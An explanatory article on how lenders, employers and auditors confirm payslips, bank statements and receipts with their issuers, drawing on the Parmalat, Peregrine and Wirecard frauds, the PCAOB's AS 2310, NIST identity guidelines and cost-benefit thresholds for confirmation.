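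Suppose a lender receives 10,000 payslips, of which 100 are forgeries. Four-fifths of the genuine ones have a valid signature, and forgers can't produce one. The lender can accept 7,920 payslips after an automatic check, which leaves 1,980 genuine ones and all 100 forgeries. Forgeries make up 4.8% of the remaining payslips, compared with 1% of the original 10,000.

Signatures help the lender decide which payslips to check more closely. But about 95% of the applicants with unsigned payslips are honest, and they may be the ones who work for small firms, are paid in cash or have recently moved from another country. If the lender refused every unsigned payslip, it would turn away almost 20 honest applicants for each forger. Forgers would claim to work for companies that don't sign, however, if the lender accepted unsigned payslips without further checks.

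## When must a document be confirmed with its issuer?

A lender that receives an unsigned payslip can ask the employer what it paid the applicant. This out-of-band confirmation can expose even an edit that leaves no trace in the file, because the answer comes from the employer's records. It costs more than inspecting the file, though, and some very large frauds have passed this check because the fraudster also controlled the answer.

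### How to confirm a document

Suppose a payslip shows that a dental clinic paid Ana Ruiz $4,800 after tax on 30 April.

1. The lender writes down the specific claim it is relying on, including the name, the employer, the date and the amount.
2. It finds the clinic's phone number or address in a company register, or in another source that Ruiz doesn't control. It ignores the number on the payslip, because a forger can print any number there.
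3. With Ruiz's permission, it sends its question to whoever runs the clinic's payroll.
4. The clinic answers the lender directly. If Ruiz forwards the answer, the lender just has another document that she submitted.
5. The lender records who answered, when, through which channel and what they said, and follows up any difference from the payslip.

The wording of the question can affect how reliable the answer is. A busy clerk may say yes to "Did you pay her $4,800?" without checking, but has to look up the figure to answer "How much did you pay her?" PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the US standard on how auditors of listed companies confirm information with outsiders, calls the second kind of request a blank form. It notes that blank forms may give more reliable evidence but get fewer replies, because they take more effort to answer.

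The question to the issuer also has to cover any detail that might have been changed. In the loan packages that Ren and colleagues tested, the balances were genuine but the names were false, so a bank that confirmed only the balance would have made the forgery more believable.

### Forms of confirmation

With positive pay, a company sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued, so the bank can confirm a check against the list without contacting the company. Most other verifiers have to ask the issuer about each document.

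A lender can check a borrower's income with the employer or payroll company. Some large US employers send payroll data to a service such as Equifax's The Work Number, which can answer lenders within seconds. A borrower can also sign a form that lets the lender obtain transcripts of past tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A transcript doesn't show last month's pay, but a borrower would have had to lie to the IRS for it to support a false income, and would usually have paid tax on the invented money.

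For bank statements, the applicant can log in to their bank and authorize it to send account data to the lender, usually through an intermediary. The lender then gets the transactions themselves instead of a PDF that lists them. The lender can see that $4,800 arrived each month, but not why. A friend could have sent the money and labelled it "salary", so the lender may still want to ask the employer.

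Public registers can confirm that a company exists, that someone owns a house or that a doctor has a licence, but not that the company issued a particular invoice.

The best source for confirming a receipt is often the employer's own card record, though it usually doesn't list the items bought. Software that matches receipts to card records has to allow for legitimate differences, such as a tip added after the till printed the receipt.

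Companies use call-backs when a supplier sends new bank details. A thief may have changed only the bank details on an otherwise genuine invoice. An employee phones the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, never the one in the message, and asks the supplier to state its account number.

### Three frauds that survived confirmation

Auditors have long asked banks to confirm how much money a company holds. At Parmalat, Peregrine Financial and Wirecard, the auditors had what looked like confirmation of money that didn't exist.

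#### Parmalat

At the end of 2002, Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary of the Italian dairy company Parmalat, supposedly held €3.95 billion (about $4.9 billion) in cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. Neither the bank account nor the assets existed. According to *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's description of its charges, Bonlat's auditors approved its financial statements on the basis of a forged confirmation.

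According to Storelli's *Corporate Governance Failures*, Parmalat's former finance chief testified that he and his colleagues picked Bank of America at random and forged the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer.

The deception lasted until December 2003, when Italy's market regulator pressed the auditor, Grant Thornton, to ask the bank for official confirmation. The bank replied by fax that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the earlier confirmation, dated 6 March 2003, was false, according to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*. About €3.9 billion of the €4.2 billion in cash and similar assets that Parmalat had declared did not exist, and the company was insolvent by the end of the month.

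The false confirmation affected more than Bonlat's own accounts, because Deloitte, by then the group's main auditor, relied heavily on Grant Thornton's work on the offshore subsidiaries. Parmalat executives testified that two partners at Grant Thornton's Italian affiliate knowingly helped with the fraud, which the partners denied. Asking the bank directly protects an auditor from forgers, but investors are still at risk if the auditor is willing to accept a false answer.

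#### Peregrine Financial

Peregrine Financial Group, a US futures broker, was supposed to keep its customers' money in separate bank accounts. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, had the bank's statements delivered directly to him and made counterfeits within hours, according to his confession, quoted in *Confirmation.com’s Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud* (Fox, 2012). He used Photoshop and inkjet printers to forge statements showing more than $200 million in an account that had held an average of about $15.7 million since 2005, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC.

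Confirmation didn't expose Wasendorf's fraud at Peregrine because he secretly controlled the post office box given as the bank's address. The firm's auditor let its staff prepare her confirmation request and choose the recipient. She then mailed the request to that box, and Wasendorf returned it with a bank employee's forged signature. The CFTC (2013) permanently barred her from practising before it.

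The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, made a similar mistake. Roth (2012), its chief executive, told the US Senate that the NFA had mailed its requests in 2010 and 2011 to a post office box it found on a letter that appeared to come from the bank. The auditor and the NFA were much less independent of each other than they seemed, because both relied on an address that Wasendorf supplied.

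In 2011 a bank employee did give the NFA the true balance of only about $7 million, according to an outside review described in RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* (2013). The NFA's field supervisor didn't compare this with Peregrine's figures, and a junior auditor accepted a "corrected" copy without question. RCM Alternatives had earlier quoted a press report that the correction was a fax showing more than $200 million, and that investigators believed Wasendorf controlled the fax number it came from.

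The fraud ended after the NFA began using Confirmation.com, an electronic service that passes requests to bank staff whose identity it has already checked. The service needed Wasendorf's permission to query the account, which he resisted giving for months before agreeing on 8 July 2012. The next day he attempted suicide and left a confession. The NFA then had the bank's manager join a conference call, and the manager said the account held about $5 million. The reply through Confirmation.com showed a balance of about $6 million at the end of 2011, while Peregrine's version of the bank statement had shown about $220 million for the same date.

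Fox founded Confirmation.com, so he has a reason to give it credit. But farmdoc daily (2016), a University of Illinois publication, also says that Wasendorf's interceptions worked until the NFA switched to electronic confirmation. The switch probably mattered because Wasendorf could no longer choose the address where the NFA sent its requests. A call to the bank's published number might have exposed him years earlier. He took more than $215 million and was sentenced to 50 years in prison.

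#### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, said it had €1.9 billion in trustee-managed accounts in Asia. For several years its auditor, EY, reportedly relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself, without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines.

In June 2020 both Philippine banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that documents listing the balances were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard conceded that the €1.9 billion probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency within days.

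EY needed to confirm the balance with the bank, which was the issuer, even though the trustee seemed independent. Even then, EY could have received a false answer if it had written to the wrong person at the bank, since both Philippine banks took action against junior employees over the false documents. A central department that handles confirmations is safer than a named contact at a branch.

### What US auditors must now do

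For audits of financial years that end on or after 15 June 2025, AS 2310 requires auditors to seek confirmation of cash that a company keeps with others, or to look directly at the bank's records. The previous standard required confirmation of money that customers owed, but not of cash. Most auditors were already confirming cash, but the chair of the PCAOB, which regulates these auditors, said the difference made no sense, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation*.

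Several of the standard's requirements deal with the weaknesses that these frauds exploited:

- The auditor selects what to confirm, makes sure that the request has the right address, sends it directly and receives the reply directly.
- If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor asks the bank to send it again. If it doesn't, the auditor treats the request as unanswered.
- A reply from a different address than the one on the request is a warning sign, as is a reply that identifies no sender or doesn't include the original request.
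- If the reply differs from the company's figures, the auditor has to work out whether the accounts are wrong.
- If the company could override the security of an electronic confirmation service, for example because it owns a stake in it, the auditor can't use that service.

The PCAOB also does not count an oral answer as a response, so the phone call about Peregrine would not have confirmed anything under its rule. The call would still have been a very good reason to investigate.

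Some auditors send "negative" requests, which ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Under the standard, these aren't enough on their own. A letter sent to an abandoned post office box would get no reply, which would look like agreement.

Rules alone don't solve the problem. The CFTC found that Peregrine's auditor had broken auditing standards already in force and lacked the expertise to audit a futures broker.

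### What NIST requires for identity checks

In 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published guidelines for proving people's identity online (SP 800-63A-4), mainly for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them. Under NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview*, a checker who examines a driver's licence must also compare the person's main details with an authoritative or credible source. Those details must include a government identifier, and normally include the person's name, date of birth and address.

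An authoritative source is the issuer or a service with direct access to the issuer's records. NIST's examples include state motor vehicle departments, the Social Security Administration, and a service that checks licence details for the states. A credible source must be regulated, and its information must be traceable to an authoritative source or something it has compared across several sources.

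The two lower assurance levels, IAL1 and IAL2, require this comparison. At IAL2, the checker can instead rely on details that carry a valid digital signature from the issuer, according to NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*.

NIST requires a comparison with records as well as document inspection, and the error rates it allows for automated inspection show why. Its minimum standard lets software accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 documents are forged, software that just meets this standard would miss 10 forgeries and flag the other 90 along with 990 genuine documents, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

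A match with official records doesn't prove that the right person is applying, because a thief may have copied someone else's true details. The checker also has to link the applicant to the evidence, for example by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph or mailing a code to an address it has checked. NIST prohibits using questions about personal history to make this link.

These guidelines cover identity, so a lender that follows them still knows nothing about the applicant's income.

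### When confirmation is worth its cost

A verifier should confirm a document if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the document is forged, given what inspection found, L is the loss if the verifier accepts a forgery, and c is the cost of confirming. Dividing c by L gives the chance of forgery above which confirmation pays. If a query costs $5, it is worth confirming a document for a $100,000 loan when the chance of forgery is above 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. For a $50 receipt, the chance has to be above 10%.

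If 1% of receipts were forged, Claude Sonnet's results in *GPT4o-Receipt* imply that about 12% of the receipts it flagged and 0.03% of those it accepted would be forgeries. The employer should therefore spend $5 to confirm a $50 receipt that Claude flagged, since the expected loss is about $6, but not one that it accepted, since the expected loss is less than 2 cents.

A lender should confirm both. Suppose it has 10,000 applications for $100,000 loans, each with one important document, and Claude does equally well on these. Claude accepts 9,210 documents, including about three forgeries. Confirming all 9,210 costs about $46,000 and could prevent losses of up to $300,000. A verifier with the same false positive rate would need a recall above 99.5% to make confirmation unnecessary. No verifier tested on documents comes close to that against forgers who adapt.

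#### Choosing a verifier that will be followed by confirmation

For small claims, the verifier with the highest recall may not be the best choice. Here are the results for 10,000 receipts of $50 each if 1% are forged and the employer pays $5 to confirm each flagged receipt.

| Verifier | Receipts to confirm | Cost of confirming | Forged claims stopped | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 790 | $3,950 | $4,850 | $900 |
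| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 309 | $1,545 | $4,050 | $2,505 |
| None, confirm everything | 10,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | −$45,000 |

Gemini misses more forgeries but saves the employer almost three times as much, because it sends far fewer genuine receipts for confirmation. For large loans, the cost of a missed forgery would outweigh this advantage if the lender confirmed only flagged documents.

#### What the rule leaves out

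The loss is often less than the full amount. A borrower who inflates their income may still repay the loan, and a lender can sometimes recover part of the debt by selling the house. If a forgery costs the lender $30,000 on average, the threshold rises from 0.005% to about 0.017%, which is still below the 0.03% for documents that Claude accepted.

Confirmation can also miss forgeries. If it exposes only 80% of them, the verifier should divide the threshold by 0.8, so a $50 receipt would need a 12.5% chance of forgery to justify confirmation. A lender that has to ask an employer, a bank and the tax authority also pays for three queries instead of one.

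On the other hand, the rule understates the benefit of checking people who make many claims. The employee of AppZen's customer who submitted 45 fake receipts had claimed a little under $2,250 in total. If one $5 query could expose all of them, it would be worth making when the chance of forgery was as low as about 0.2%.

Employees who learn the threshold can keep their forgeries below it, so the employer should also confirm a small random sample of receipts. Without such a sample, the employer can only guess at p.

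#### What to confirm and how a model can help

The table applies the rule to four common cases. The amounts are examples, and each query costs $5.

| Document | Example loss | Confirm above | Where to check | How a model can help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense receipt | $50 | 10% | Card record first, then the merchant | Extract the merchant, date and total, and find unusual patterns across an employee's claims |
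| Insurance invoice | $2,000 | 0.25% | The repairer, clinic or shop | Compare the invoice with photographs and policy dates, and choose which items to confirm |
| Loan document | $100,000 | 0.005% | Employer, bank or tax authority | Extract names, account numbers and income, compare them across files, and draft the questions |
| Identity document | Hard to price | Always | Issuing agency or a service with access to its records | Read the fields, compare the barcode with the printed text, and send mismatches to a person |

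The cost of confirming a document depends heavily on the source. Once an employer has set up software to match receipts against card records, each comparison might cost a cent, so the threshold for a $50 receipt falls to 0.02%. The employer should then match every card receipt. Asking a restaurant about a cash purchase could take an employee 20 minutes, which is rarely worth it for one lunch.

In all four cases, a model can help by turning a document into specific claims that someone can check. It can also choose the most useful question to ask. If a payslip and a bank statement disagree about an employer's name, the lender should ask about the employer before the exact pay.

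The model shouldn't take the issuer's contact details from the document, because a forger can list an address they control, as happened with Peregrine's post office box. A company that lets an AI agent send the queries should give it a directory of contacts that submitters can't change. It should also keep the issuer's reply separate from the submitted files, so that text hidden in a PDF can't pass for that reply.

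Lenders shouldn't use the model to decide whether to confirm the main evidence of income with its issuer. Even the model's most confident verdict is unlikely to bring the chance of forgery below 1 in 20,000. The model can still help lenders find bad applications before they pay for any queries.

### What the mortgage industry said in 2026

Public comments from 2026 fit this reasoning, although they came mostly from people who advise lenders or sell them fraud checks. Peter Idziak, a US mortgage attorney, said that people can now use a chatbot to change a bank statement, which used to take a graphic designer, so lenders have to verify employment and bank statements (Sexton, 2026, *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*).

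Idziak had also seen borrowers generate fake loan estimates, the forms that set out a lender's offer, and show them to brokers as proof of a better deal elsewhere. The broker might lower its price to match the fake offer. That loss is small compared with the loss from a bad loan, and the supposed issuer is a competitor with little reason to answer the broker's questions.

Ocrolus, which sells document analysis to mortgage lenders, checks whether the numbers add up, whether the metadata shows signs of an editing tool, and whether the pixels have changed. Rebecca Seward, a vice president there, told Sexton that lenders lose money when they find a bad file after processing most of the application. Lenders therefore have a reason to inspect and confirm documents early, even though some applicants will drop out after the lender has paid for a query.

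In Australia, Richard Atkinson of the credit bureau Experian said that finding AI-generated payslips and bank statements by manual review was "nearing on impossible" (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Experian’s fraud chief says AI documents ‘near impossible’ to detect*). He thought mortgages and vehicle finance were the most exposed. Experian sells fraud checks, and he gave no detection rate, but Ren and colleagues' small study of loan reviewers is consistent with his claim.

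His comments followed an investigation by Australia's financial crime agency, which analysed data from ten major banks and found suspected mortgage fraud that could total hundreds of millions of dollars. The agency referred mortgage brokers, accountants and lawyers to other authorities. It isn't clear how much of the suspected fraud involved AI-generated documents. But a lender may treat an accountant's letter as independent support for a borrower's income, and these referrals are a reason to check that income with the tax authority too.

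### Practical objections

#### Cost and delay

An employer can reduce delays by paying small expense claims immediately and confirming some of them later. If a receipt turns out to be forged, the employer can usually recover the money from the employee's next claim or payslip, where the law allows. A lender may never recover the money, so it should confirm a borrower's documents before it pays out.

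The cost of confirming a document should include the profit lost when honest applicants give up. Suppose a $5 query also makes one honest applicant in 1,000 go elsewhere, and each lost applicant would have brought in $2,000 of profit. Each query then costs $7. A $7 cost barely matters for a $100,000 loan, but it would make confirmation a poor choice for many small loans.

#### Privacy

An applicant may not want their employer to know they are looking for a loan. A bank-data connection avoids this but can reveal every purchase, including medical bills and political donations. Lenders can often ask for much less. To check an income of $4,800, a lender may need only the salary deposits from the past three months, and sometimes only a yes-or-no answer. The lender should delete the data once it has recorded the answer, unless the law requires it to keep them.

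Applicants who refuse should have a real alternative. For example, a lender could accept a tax transcript instead of a bank connection. Refusal isn't proof of fraud, even though Wasendorf resisted electronic confirmation for months. Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud* quotes Fox calling such resistance a red flag, but auditors deal with companies that have a duty to open their books, while a private borrower may refuse just to protect their privacy.

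#### Issuers that don't reply

A small employer may ignore a letter from an unknown lender, and a closed restaurant can't answer. A document remains unconfirmed if its issuer doesn't reply, but that doesn't show it was forged. Under AS 2310, auditors have to follow up and then look for other evidence. For an unpaid invoice, they can check whether the customer later paid it, or examine shipping records. A lender could similarly look for salary deposits in bank data if the employer doesn't answer.

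Large issuers can also improve the confirmation process themselves. After 2008, Bank of America told auditors that it would no longer accept paper requests, according to an NFA director quoted by RCM Alternatives. RCM Alternatives says such outside pressure helped push the NFA towards electronic confirmation.

#### Applicants without records

A rule that rejects everyone without a matching record would exclude some honest people who have no bank account, no current address or no official record that matches their name. NIST requires identity checkers to have a documented process for such exceptions. It recommends using trained staff, called trusted referees, who can consider an applicant's circumstances and other evidence. If no suitable records exist, a referee may compare the applicant's documents with one another. The checker can also let someone who has proved their own identity vouch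 for the applicant.

This is more humane than automatic rejection, but it brings back some of the weaknesses of inspection. A forger may claim to have no records to reach a referee. A lender could limit the damage by starting with a smaller loan, which requires less certainty because less money is at risk.

#### Impersonation on the confirming channel

A forger who expects a phone call can set up a company website that lists a friend's number and have the friend confirm the salary. A lender that finds the number through its own web search would still reach the friend. Official registers, older records and the lender's own files are safer sources for the number, because the forger would have had to change them in advance.

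NIST requires identity checkers to send notice of a completed check to an address or phone number they have validated, with instructions for disputing it, so that a victim of impersonation has a chance to object. But it warns that relatives can intercept a mailed code and that thieves can have mail forwarded.

Sometimes the real issuer answers and lies. A small employer, for example, may be the applicant's cousin. AS 2310 tells auditors to consider whether the confirming party is willing to answer and free from bias, and lenders can do the same. For a large loan, the lender can compare the employer's answer with bank deposits and a tax transcript. The lie would then hold up only if the cousin had paid the false salary, or at least reported it to the tax authority, months before the loan application.
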